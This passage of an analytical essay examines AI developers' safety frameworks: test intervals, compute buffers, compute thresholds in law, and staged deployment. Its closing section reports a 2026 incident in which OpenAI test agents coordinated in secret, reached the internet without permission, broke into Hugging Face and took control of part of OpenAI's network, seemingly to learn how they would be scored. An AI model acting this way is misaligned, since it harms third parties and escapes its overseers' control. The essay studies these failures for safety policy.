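| 81x | 1.44x | 1.04x | 1.4x |
| 1,000x | 1.78x | none | none |

The 35x row is Anthropic's 2024 estimate of past growth, and 1,000x is roughly what Anthropic said growth would be if that pace doubled. At 1,000x a year, the 4x rise takes less than two and a half months, and the model passes the dangerous level while staff are still testing it, even without a sudden jump. At 81x a year, the policy works only if the tests finish within about 34 days.

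Errors in the tests use up the same small margin. For example, a model tested halfway through training has not yet had post-training. If post-training adds more than 1.25x in effective compute, it uses up the whole tolerance at a growth rate of 9x a year, even if nothing unexpected happens.

These figures assume the worst timing, and most jumps would come at a better time. Suppose a 4x jump comes on top of an ordinary 4x interval, so that the model grows 16x between tests and passes the alarm level. If the alarm level is equally likely to lie anywhere in that rise, measured in doublings, the model will also have passed the dangerous level about 42% of the time. With a 100x jump instead, the figure is about 73%. Testing under the 2023 rules would therefore have caught many jumps before the dangerous level, though it could not guarantee this.

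### A buffer in compute is not a buffer in skill

The calculation assumes the 6x buffer is in place. To create that buffer, a tester has to know what score a model with a sixth of a dangerous model's effective compute would get, and set the alarm threshold at that score.

Anthropic drew the ASL-3 line for autonomy at 50% success on a set of tasks. If the success rate on a skill rises ten percentage points with each doubling of effective compute, a model with one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the line would score about 24%, and an alarm set there would work well. But if the skill behaves like the ten-step task described earlier, and the success rate on each step rises ten points per doubling, the same model would complete only about 2% of the tasks. In 50 attempts, it would have a more than one-in-three chance of failing every time, and the testers would probably attribute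 a single success to luck.

Both alarms have the same buffer in compute, but only the first gives a usable warning. Testers can't tell which kind of skill a test measures until they see how scores change in larger models. For the most dangerous skills, they would have to build the dangerous model to find out. Some skills may stay at chance until a model reaches a certain quality, as Du and colleagues found on several tasks. In that case, testers can't tell from scores when a model is a factor of six in effective compute short of that point. This would be a problem even if effective compute were a perfect unit.

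Testers can avoid some of this problem by scoring single steps or testing easier versions of the dangerous task. They then have to judge how much easier those versions are, which Anthropic found it could not do.

### The 2024 revision

When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late. The delay did no harm, and the company said the extra time had improved the tests. But it took the delay as a sign that three months between tests was too short. It said the schedule had pushed teams to test often rather than test thoroughly and improve their methods.

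The October 2024 policy therefore called for a full round of tests after a 4x rise in effective compute or after six months of post-training improvements. Anthropic dropped the 6x buffer, saying the science of testing could not yet support a figure, and relied instead on the informal forecasts mentioned earlier. In 2023 it had promised to forecast each model's abilities before training, but only to inform its executives and board. If it had published those forecasts, outsiders would now have part of the record they need to tell smooth growth from jumps.

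Anthropic estimated that effective compute grows 35x a year, which is 5.9x in six months and about 8x in seven, allowing a further month for testing. The old 6x buffer would therefore have been too small for the new six-month interval, even without any surprises. Post-training alone could also matter a great deal. Earlier in 2024, Anthropic's teams had guessed that three more months of better techniques for drawing out the model's abilities, with no further pretraining, would give Claude 3 Opus a 30% chance of setting off the autonomy alarm.

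The revision also improved the policy by making uncertainty count in favour of caution. In 2023, a model was cleared if it passed a fixed test. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic had to make the case that a model was far enough from a capability threshold, and if it could not, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. If a model fell just short of a threshold, the official in charge of the policy could also limit further training to less than 4x until safeguards were ready.

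Anthropic kept the pause in a narrower form. It would not train a model as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place. It could use quicker interim protections, which it expected would almost always make harsher steps, such as deleting weights, unnecessary.

Anthropic made two smaller changes in 2025. In March, it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below, because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. It promised instead to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This is a sensible response to how abilities develop, but a company whose model crosses two thresholds at once needs to have written the second set of tests already. In May, Anthropic kept the 4x and six-month triggers but no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders. It also activated ASL-3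 protections for some of its models that month.

### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy altogether, explaining that its thresholds had turned out much less clear than it expected. In some cases its models had plainly approached a threshold, but nobody could say whether they had crossed it. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity".

Its main example was biology, where Claude models now passed most of the tests that Anthropic could run quickly. The company could therefore no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were unclear, and stronger models tend to arrive before such studies finish. It was also hard to tell whether models had reached the threshold for automated research. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had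 concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully replace an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this possibility was becoming harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

The 2023 plan assumed a known distance between the alarm and the dangerous level. In practice, the alarm went off and stayed on for an unknown length of time, and Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. This helps a great deal with surprises. A company that adds protections once it can no longer rule out a danger, rather than waiting until the danger is certain, already has them in place if a model unexpectedly improves at the same skill.

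The ambiguity weakens the next warning even more. Once models pass all the quick tests, a 2x gain and a 100x gain produce the same perfect score. Anthropic would need harder tests to tell them apart, and in biology those are slow experiments with people.

### Reports in place of intervals

The rewritten policy has no compute interval or buffer. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing what its models can do, what protections they have and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy use the report to decide whether development should go ahead, so it is a decision point, but its timing depends on the calendar rather than on compute.

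Anthropic has updated the policy four times since February, most recently in July 2026. A report now covers models up to a cut-off date, which can be 30 days before publication. If a model enters internal use just after one cut-off, the next could therefore be up to six months away, and the report could appear a month after that. Over those seven months, effective compute grows 3.6x at a rate of 9x a year, or 13x at a rate of 81x a year.

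Anthropic's policy provides for quicker analysis of the models that matter most. When Anthropic publicly releases a significantly more capable model, it publishes an analysis of that model's risks. For a model in internal use, it must do so within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed. Growth over 30 days is modest, about 1.2x at a rate of 9x a year and 1.4x at 81x. But the policy sets no deadline for making the determination, so if Anthropic is slow to recognise a jump in capability, the 30-day period also starts late.

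The most demanding threshold in the new policy concerns the speed of AI progress. Anthropic will consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if overall capabilities improve twice as fast as it would expect and twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the work. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. In July the company added that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have slowed without AI. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

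A threshold of this kind is useful against fast, smooth growth, which the 2023 alarms did not measure. It is much less useful against a single jump, since one large step can add a dangerous skill without changing the long-run rate. Recognising a doubled rate also takes several data points, though Cotra thinks Anthropic has already passed the threshold.

The promised response to a warning has changed most. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause whenever its safeguards were not ready. It now promises to delay development only if it has a clear lead and no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model, or if all its competitors at that level have strong protections, in which case it will match them. In other situations it may still pause but has not promised to.

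The pause in Anthropic's 2023 policy did more for safety than the buffer did, but Anthropic has made the pause conditional, so the response time matters again. The 2023 policy had a 4x test interval and a 6x buffer. If the tests take no time, the safeguards take six months and training continues at 9x a year, effective compute grows 3x before the safeguards are ready, and the model is by then at twice the dangerous level. At 81x a year, it is at six times that level.

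### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And it might be impossible for one company to meet the requirements at the higher levels, since the research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need government help. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that would have defeated their purpose.

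Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on leading models. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to plan for.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post published in a personal capacity by someone writing as a member of Anthropic, expects the loss of "hard commitments" to upset people. It replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Earlier versions of the policy support this: the 2023 version allowed for loosening the rules in an extreme emergency, and a 2024 footnote said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. So the 1.25x tolerance always depended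 on Anthropic keeping its promise when that became difficult.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a response on the website of the AI governance research group GovAI, calls the reports a welcome gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. It raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it argues that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company would not keep.

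That is a fair defence of dropping the unconditional pause, but a weaker one of dropping the interval, because a company can test after every 4x rise whatever its competitors do, and needs only staff time to do it. Anthropic objected to the numbers because nobody could measure the buffer. That is a good reason not to rely on 6x, but it is also a reason to test more often or leave a wider margin. In 2023 Anthropic had suggested testing at every 2x at higher levels, which would have raised the tolerance at 9x a year from 1.25x to 2.5x.

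### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Two other leading developers set similar conditions for testing. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every 6x increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, a form of post-training.

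Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind gave a size for its buffer. If each had used Anthropic's 6x and kept training at 9x a year during a month of tests, OpenAI's buffer would have left room for a jump of about 2.5x. Google DeepMind's would have left no room for a jump, because its test interval alone would have used the whole buffer. It would have needed a buffer of about 7.2x to cover the interval and the month of tests.

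Both companies removed the compute figures in 2025:

| Framework | What triggers a round of tests | Safety buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Every 4x in effective compute, and every three months | 6x |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Every 4x, or six months of post-training gains | No figure; informal forecasts |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No compute interval; a Risk Report every three to six months | None stated |
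| OpenAI, 2023 | More than 2x, or a major breakthrough in methods | No figure |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Each leading model due for release, major internal agents, and updates with unexpectedly large gains | No figure |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Every 6x, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | Required, but no figure |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Regular tests, at no fixed interval | An alert level set to trip before the next round |

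Google DeepMind kept the most useful part of the original idea, which is to tie the safety buffer to the test interval. Its alert level is meant to show that a model might reach a dangerous threshold before the next tests. Google DeepMind also said that it might test more often, or move the alert level, if progress sped up. Without figures, though, an outsider can't check whether the buffer is large enough.

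OpenAI's 2025 triggers cover major internal systems as well as public releases. But the trigger for unexpectedly large gains works only if someone notices the gain. OpenAI still requires safeguards before release for models at its "High" level, and during development as well for models at its "Critical" level.

In the summer of 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had matched its precautions to a forecast that was too low. A framework fails in the same way when a capability jumps, even if the gain in general ability is ordinary.

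In August OpenAI paused some of its training and said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which no longer fitted the systems it was building. It promised to involve outside organisations. In the meantime it required automatic monitoring of reinforcement learning, a form of post-training based on trial and error, for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring checks every token, is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and requires about 20% more compute. OpenAI still used the old framework's Critical level when it classified Astra in September.

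This kind of monitoring shortens the time needed to notice bad behaviour from months to minutes. It doesn't reveal skills that a model hasn't used. OpenAI also decides which models need monitoring by estimating their capability, and that estimate failed in the summer. Monitoring every model in training would cost more but would not depend on the estimate.

### Against the three reference jumps

The 2023 Anthropic policy could not guarantee safety against a small jump of the full 4x. Given its test interval, a month of testing and growth of 9x a year, it would have needed a buffer of about 19x to do so. Its tests would still have caught a jump of that size more often than not, and the promised pause would then have given Anthropic time to respond. This calculation isn't possible for any later framework from the three companies. Their best protection against a small jump is the safeguards they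 already run, such as the filters Anthropic has used since 2025 to block help with biological weapons. These safeguards protect against unexpected gains only in the skills they cover.

In the worst case, a 100x jump defeats all of these frameworks. To guarantee against it, the 2023 policy would have needed a buffer of about 480x, which at growth of 9x a year would trigger the alarm nearly three years before models became dangerous. The 2024 rule that Anthropic must treat a model as dangerous unless it can show otherwise would have protected better than any test interval, because it would be very hard to show that a model that had jumped 100x was not dangerous. But the rule applied only when someone ran the tests, which could take up to six months to happen.

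If capabilities jumped far enough between tests, the next test would examine a system that could already do its testers' work and might be able to mislead them. No safety buffer helps in that case. The 2023 policy did tell staff to lock the weights immediately if a model had passed the next level, but the July 2026 policy has no such instruction.

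## Training compute as a measure of step size

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all at first scheduled their tests by effective compute. Lawmakers set their thresholds in raw compute, the number of operations in a training run. Both choices assume that compute predicts how capable the next model will be. It does so fairly well for models that improve only by learning to predict more text. Since 2024, however, much of the progress has come from other methods, and a company can achieve the gain expected from 10x more compute while barely increasing its operation count.

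### Why compute looked like the right unit

A developer can estimate the size of a training run before starting it, from the model's design and the amount of data. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, count this among the main attractions of compute for regulators. Companies already make the estimate for their own budgets, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design or data. The measure is also hard to game, because with a given method, less compute produces a weaker model. Benchmark scores are available only after training, and a company can manipulate them by choosing favorable tests or building a model that underperforms on the tests.

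The other attraction is the scaling law, the regular relation between training compute and loss. In its simplest form it is:

**L = L₀ + k · C^(−α)**

Here *L* is the loss and *C* the compute. *L₀* is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, since text is never fully predictable. Researchers find *k* and *α* by fitting the curve to a series of smaller runs. The curve falls without jumps as compute increases. If *α* is 0.1, a value chosen for illustration, each doubling of compute removes about 7% of the loss above *L₀*, and each tenfold increase removes about a fifth.

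Regulators care about risk, though, and Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". The surges in single skills described earlier come from the imperfect correlation between loss and capabilities. The gains described below change how much ability a given amount of compute produces.

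### Better algorithms

Better algorithms let a model perform as though its training run had been larger, and estimates of how fast this multiple grows differ widely. Anthropic's 2026 illustration uses 3x a year, the same rate it uses for growth in compute. Heim and Koessler give 4x a year for raw training compute, so Anthropic's 2024 figure of 35x for effective compute would leave nearly 9x a year for everything else. The 3x figure is an illustration and the 9x figure is a remainder that may include gains from post-training, so neither is a direct measurement. On either figure, a person who tracks only raw compute misses at least half of each year's doublings in effective compute.

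The gap matters more when a threshold stays fixed. Suppose lawmakers set a threshold of 10^25 operations in August 2024. Two years later, a developer could match the general performance of a model trained at that threshold with about 1.1 × 10^24 operations if algorithms improved 3x a year, or 1.2 × 10^23 if they improved 9x a year. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing time for a 10^25 run cost about $7 million, and computing per dollar was doubling roughly every two years. The equivalent run would therefore cost around $400,000 at the slower rate and $45,000 at the faster one.

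### Gains that arrive after pretraining

Pretraining is the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) asked how much later improvements are worth, measured in training compute. They worked out how much compute an unimproved model would have needed to match an improved model's score, then divided that by the compute the improved model had actually used. They ran no experiments of their own. Often they could give only a minimum, because a small improved model had beaten a much larger unimproved one.

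| Improvement | Gain, as a multiple of training compute | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Run-time cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | More than 9x | None | 10x |
| Teaching it to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20x | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Having a second model pick the best of 100 answers | More than 26x | 0.05% | 200x |
| Training that second model on each step of the reasoning, not just the final answer | A further 8x or so | 0.001% | Unchanged |
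| Better ways of choosing which computer programs to submit | About 6x | 0.45% | Under 2x |

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" found that most of the post-training improvements it surveyed raised performance as much as a more than 5x increase in training compute would. A single improvement could therefore exceed the 4x interval between evaluations in Anthropic's 2023 policy, and several would have used up the policy's entire 6x buffer. They usually cost less than 1% of the original training. Anthropic's allowance for cheap post-training covered only the techniques its testers knew about.

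The individual figures are weak evidence because inventors tend to report the tests on which their method does best, and a large multiple can simply mean that bigger models hardly improve on that test. One estimate for a set of maths problems was 1,200,000x, which reflects the method of estimation more than the model. Many gains are also narrow. Teaching a model to follow instructions gave a gain of more than 3,900x when people judged how well it followed them, but no gain on many standard language tests. Davidson and colleagues also suspect that combining several improvements to the same task gives less than the product of their separate gains.

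So a 20x gain on one test is not a 20x step in general ability, but a narrow gain can still matter for safety. Davidson and colleagues mention researchers who connected a model to robotic equipment for making chemicals. That kind of improvement could greatly affect a model's result on a chemical weapons test while barely changing its overall score.

### Reasoning and the case of GPT-5

If pretraining compute had kept growing about 100x per numbered generation, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it had released months earlier, though the exact amounts are uncertain.

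Epoch AI's explanation starts with the reasoning models of September 2024. Until then, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reinforcement learning techniques then made each tripling of post-training compute at least as useful as a tripling of pretraining compute. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, a model with the same $2 million of post-training performs equally well after only $20 million of pretraining. The total cost falls by a factor of about nine, from $202 million to $22 million.

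OpenAI could in principle have applied the same post-training techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks that would have taken more experiments, more specialised training data and more time than OpenAI had under pressure from competitors. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model, which beat GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

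*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, fits a curve of benchmark performance against pretraining compute using eight Llama 3 models of very different sizes. Meta released them within eight months in 2024, too short a time for algorithms to improve much. GPT-4.5, which used ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, performed as well as the curve predicted, or slightly better. The scaling law still held, but more pretraining had become an expensive way to improve performance.

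Raw training compute reflected little of the capability gain after GPT-4. In the two and a half years after its release, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, including o3, according to Epoch AI. On the Epoch index, o3 scored about 21 points above GPT-4, a gain that would have taken three and a half years at the earlier pace of 6 points a year. A rule requiring tests after every 4x rise in raw compute would not have triggered any between GPT-4 and o3.

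This flaw in the measure is partly temporary. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute, it would catch up within eight months, and a further tripling would then add a large and visible amount of compute. Epoch AI therefore expected the next GPT generation to use more training compute again, probably more than GPT-4.5. This is a problem for safety because training compute rises noticeably only after developers scale up a new technique. The early gains, here worth about 10x, take little compute and so come without warning.

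### Run-time budgets, teachers and copies

A developer can also improve results by using more compute at run time, when people use the model, instead of more training compute. AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, writes many candidate programs and filters them by running them on example tests. In figures that Davidson and colleagues took from its makers, a small version that wrote a million candidates beat a larger one that wrote a thousand, although the larger one had taken about 100 times as much compute to train. Writing a thousand times as many candidates thus made up for a 100x difference in training compute, the size of a large jump, without any retraining. This works best where a computer can check the answers, as it can for much hacking. Because a model's ability depends on how much compute it uses at run time, a tester who uses little can miss abilities that an attacker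 who uses more could bring out.

Distillation trains a small model on a larger one's answers. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a 13-billion-weight model called Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests after learning from OpenAI's models, a gain of about 10x. The distillation used about 2.5% of Orca's training compute. Because distillation needs a more capable teacher, it cannot improve the most capable models, but it can transfer their abilities to models far below any compute threshold. If a regulator adds the teacher's compute to the student's, even a tiny student can have a very large total, but leaving it out makes the student look harmless. Epoch AI gives this as one reason training compute is hard to define.

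Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* notes that open models that can run on a personal computer trail the leading models so closely that new capabilities will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. Policymakers would therefore have little time to respond to a new capability.

Training compute works least well as a measure for groups of cooperating agents. Davidson and colleagues examined a system in which a model explores several approaches to a problem and learns from its mistakes. GPT-3.5 in this system outperformed plain GPT-4 at programming, which implies a gain equivalent to more than 10 times the training compute, at about 80 times the run-time cost. But for software that lets a model run code, store memories or browse the web, they consider it meaningless to convert the gain into training compute. No plain language model of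 any size can do those things, so no amount of extra training would match the gain. Training compute also stays the same however many copies of a model are at work. Anthropic warned in 2023 that it might be hard to predict the capabilities of a large collection of models working together.

### Why effective compute measures too late

Effective compute was supposed to fix most of these problems. Anthropic's 2023 definition covered improvements in pretraining and fine-tuning, and the company planned to track them through measures such as test-set loss. By 2025 Anthropic had replaced loss with a weighted mix of datasets relevant to its capability thresholds, an approach it called an open research question. It had also narrowed the definition to the pretrained model. It tracked post-training gains by elapsed time, in six-month blocks, because it had no metric for them. The narrower definition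 therefore left out post-training, where reasoning models had just made their gains.

Heim and Koessler point out that effective compute is only as good as the performance measure behind it. Loss changes smoothly, but it is no better a measure of danger than raw compute. Tests of dangerous skills are closer to what matters, but their scores can jump. The choice of measure can even determine whether a new model counts as a step forward or back. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at coding, but it might well have a higher test-set loss, since its developer pretrained it less.

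Small errors also grow when a tester converts performance back into compute. Turned around, the scaling law gives:

**effective compute = (k / (L − L₀))^(1/α)**

With *α* at 0.1, the exponent is ten. If a tester overestimates the loss above the floor by 5%, the estimate of effective compute is about 1.6x too low. That error is larger than the 1.5x margin between the 4x test interval and the 6x buffer in Anthropic's 2023 rules. A 15% overestimate makes effective compute look about 4x too low, which is enough to miss a full interval between tests.

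A deeper problem is that a rule requiring tests when a model's effective compute has risen 4x depends on a measurement that only testing can provide. Developers can sometimes avoid this circularity. In 2025 Anthropic used quick automated tests to decide whether a model needed a full assessment, and it tracked effective compute during pretraining so it could notice a large step partway through a run. This works if scores on the quick tests rise with the dangerous skill. But even then, developers measure a step only after taking it, and a company that wants to stop short of a threshold needs to know the size of the step in advance.

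A developer can forecast a planned model's effective compute by multiplying the planned training compute by the gain that a method showed on small models. This is reasonable for methods that have been used for several generations of models. It is much riskier for new ones, because the value of an improvement can change with model size, as Davidson and colleagues found. Step-by-step reasoning helps large models more than small ones, so a trial on small models would have underestimated its benefit.

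### The legal lines at 10^25 and 10^26

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the threshold is still a useful reference point.

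Common estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, above the European line and below the American one. Most leading models up to September 2025, including o3, probably also fell between the two lines, since even three times GPT-4's compute is only 6 × 10^25. GPT-4.5, at ten times GPT-4's compute, would have crossed both. A reasoning model that matched GPT-4.5 with a tenth of the pretraining would be back at GPT-4's level of compute. The American line, at 10^26, would therefore have covered GPT-4.5, which a cheaper model soon outperformed, but missed much of the rest of the frontier.

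Even the lower threshold misses some strong models. A commenter on *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimated that two Chinese models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, each took about 3 × 10^24 operations to pretrain. Either would have needed more than twice that much compute in later training to reach the European threshold.

The AI Act's preamble counts training done after pretraining, along with the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much and, with one exception, never more than about 14% in the cases they knew of. That was sensible in early 2024, but given the rapid growth in post-training compute that Epoch AI describes, the European method is now better.

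#### Filter or measure

Heim and Koessler propose training compute as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, not as a measure of risk. Regulators could then ignore the many other models. Because compute is a crude measure, they argue, it should trigger only light duties, such as notification and testing, and test results should determine any more burdensome ones. Developers could drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary.

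Heim and Koessler wrote partly in reply to Hooker, who in 2024 questioned whether compute tracks risk at all and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. They granted that better algorithms erode a fixed threshold and that a new approach might make pretraining less important, but they expected any such shift to be gradual. A few months later, reasoning models cut the pretraining needed for a given performance to roughly a tenth. Heim and Koessler's defence of compute had its own hidden premise of smooth change, and Hooker's warning has held up better on this point.

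The argument for using a compute threshold as a filter still holds in a weaker form. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some paperwork and tests, but a dangerous model below it may get no scrutiny at all. The AI Act partly addresses this by listing other grounds for treating a model as a systemic risk, including its capabilities and number of users. These grounds only help if somebody notices the model. Heim and Koessler also note that algorithmic progress doesn't always call for a lower threshold, since society may get better at coping with models of a given ability.

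### What compute still bounds

In doublings, the step from one model to the next is roughly a sum:

**step = growth in raw compute + better algorithms + post-training gains + run-time gains**

Only the first term, raw compute, is known before training begins. As long as methods don't get worse, the other terms are zero or more, so compute gives the minimum step size. A developer that trains with ten times the compute should expect at least a 10x step. Safety planning also needs an upper bound, which has to allow for the other terms. Suppose a run uses 4x more compute, half a year of better algorithms adds 1.7x, and a new post-training technique adds about 10x, as large a surprise as the one in 2024. The total is nearly 70x, over eleven times the 6x buffer in Anthropic's first policy, before counting any extra compute at run time.

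Compute remains a good guide to who can attempt the largest pretraining runs, since few organisations can assemble the chips. A developer's total compute is more informative, because pretraining, reinforcement learning, experiments and run-time reasoning all draw on the same supply. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users, and that its spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI's models also became more capable in 2025, even though it released a flagship model trained with less compute than its predecessor. These are rough estimates based on press reports. Regulators couldn't use a developer's total compute to decide which model to examine, but it could help them decide how often to examine its models.

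For single models, the most practical replacement combines several measures. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing training compute with capability tests to find the most capable models, and with user numbers to find the most widely used. Testers could also account for run-time compute by giving each model the same dangerous task at several budgets, each ten times the last, and recording how fast the success rate climbs. If a model failed at $10 and succeeded at $1,000, its developer would know that an attacker could succeed with the same model by spending 100 times more.

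## Staged deployment

Even a careful test covers only the situations its designers thought of. Staged deployment adds evidence from real use. A developer gives a new system to a few people, fixes what goes wrong, and then gives more people access. OpenAI's argument for learning from releases depends on this process.

### How stages limit harm

Suppose 1,000 people use a model for a month and nobody has a serious problem. The true rate of problems could still be about 3 in 1,000, because at that rate there is a 5% chance that 1,000 users would have none. If the developer then admits 10,000 people, it should prepare for up to 30 incidents. If each stage is ten times larger than the last and passes without an incident, that number stays at about 30 however large the stages become. A developer that jumps from 1,000 users to a million should prepare for up to 3,000 incidents.

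Thirty incidents are tolerable if each is a leaked password, but not if a single one could kill thousands of people. People must therefore be able to recover from the worst thing the system might do in the first stage.

Staged deployment also depends on dangers appearing at small scale. The calculation assumes that every user has the same independent chance of encountering a problem. It fails if problems come from many copies of a system interacting, if attackers are missing from the early stages, or if, as Yudkowsky expects, a system behaves well until it has a real chance of escaping control.

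After a jump in capability, a system may be too dangerous to release even to a few users, and those users may not discover its new abilities before the next stage begins.

### From GPT-2 to the restricted releases of 2026

When OpenAI announced its text-writing model GPT-2, it feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. According to the blog post *Release Strategies and Language Models*, OpenAI published its results in February 2019 but held back the full 1.5-billion-weight model until November.

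OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019, starting with the smallest model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the time between releases allowed OpenAI to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Outsiders could study a weaker version before they had a stronger one, which is the kind of small step that staged deployment needs. Nothing OpenAI learned in that time persuaded it to withhold the full model. The case shows that a developer can carry out a staged release, but not that the stages would catch a serious danger.

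Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, later accused the company of "rewriting history" about the GPT-2 launch. He objected that a new OpenAI post on safety subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). A small stage will rarely produce such evidence, so a developer that follows this rule will nearly always move on to the next stage.

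The restricted releases of 2026 were instead meant mainly to keep hacking capabilities away from attackers. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with limited cyber features. Tests had already shown that both models were unusually good at hacking, so the developers did not need early users to discover the danger.

Releasing a model only to trusted organisations can show how useful its skills are to them and whether they find ways around the restrictions. It can't show much about attackers, because the developer chose the users to exclude them. A trial without incident is therefore weak evidence that an open release would be safe. The restricted release does gain time, but only until someone else offers a model with similar skills.

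### The Hugging Face incident

The worst AI incidents of the summer of 2026 happened before any public stage of deployment. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and into Hugging Face's systems.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each one, a model must attack software through a specified flaw and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. It turned off its usual filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do.

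OpenAI wrote in its technical report that an internal research model carried out most of the attack. The company had trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents (running copies of a model that can use tools), and never intended to release it. OpenAI meant the agents in this test to work separately, without internet access.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days at OpenAI, which had launched tens of thousands of agents. One agent, stuck on an impossible task, found that it could leave messages for the others on a shared service that supplied software packages. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had joined in, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

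The agents had already worked out how to calculate the hidden data for any task. But they had read the published description of the test, and in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the data. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test contained no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

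In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models were trying to get the test solutions. The correction matters because a developer that misunderstands the cause will fix the wrong problem. Hiding the solutions better would not have stopped agents that already had them.

Most of the warning signs came weeks before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How people responded |
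|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another during training and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of this activity |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | Staff traced an alert to the hacking test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared service until it crashed | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known weaknesses |
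| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI had just restarted the tests and did not detect this |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of part of OpenAI's own network | An alert led OpenAI to investigate, stop the tests and connect them to the attack |

In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They also obtained some private data. OpenAI didn't notice anything wrong until eleven days after the agents regained internet access, and by then Hugging Face had announced the intrusion.

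### Why the tests did not foresee it

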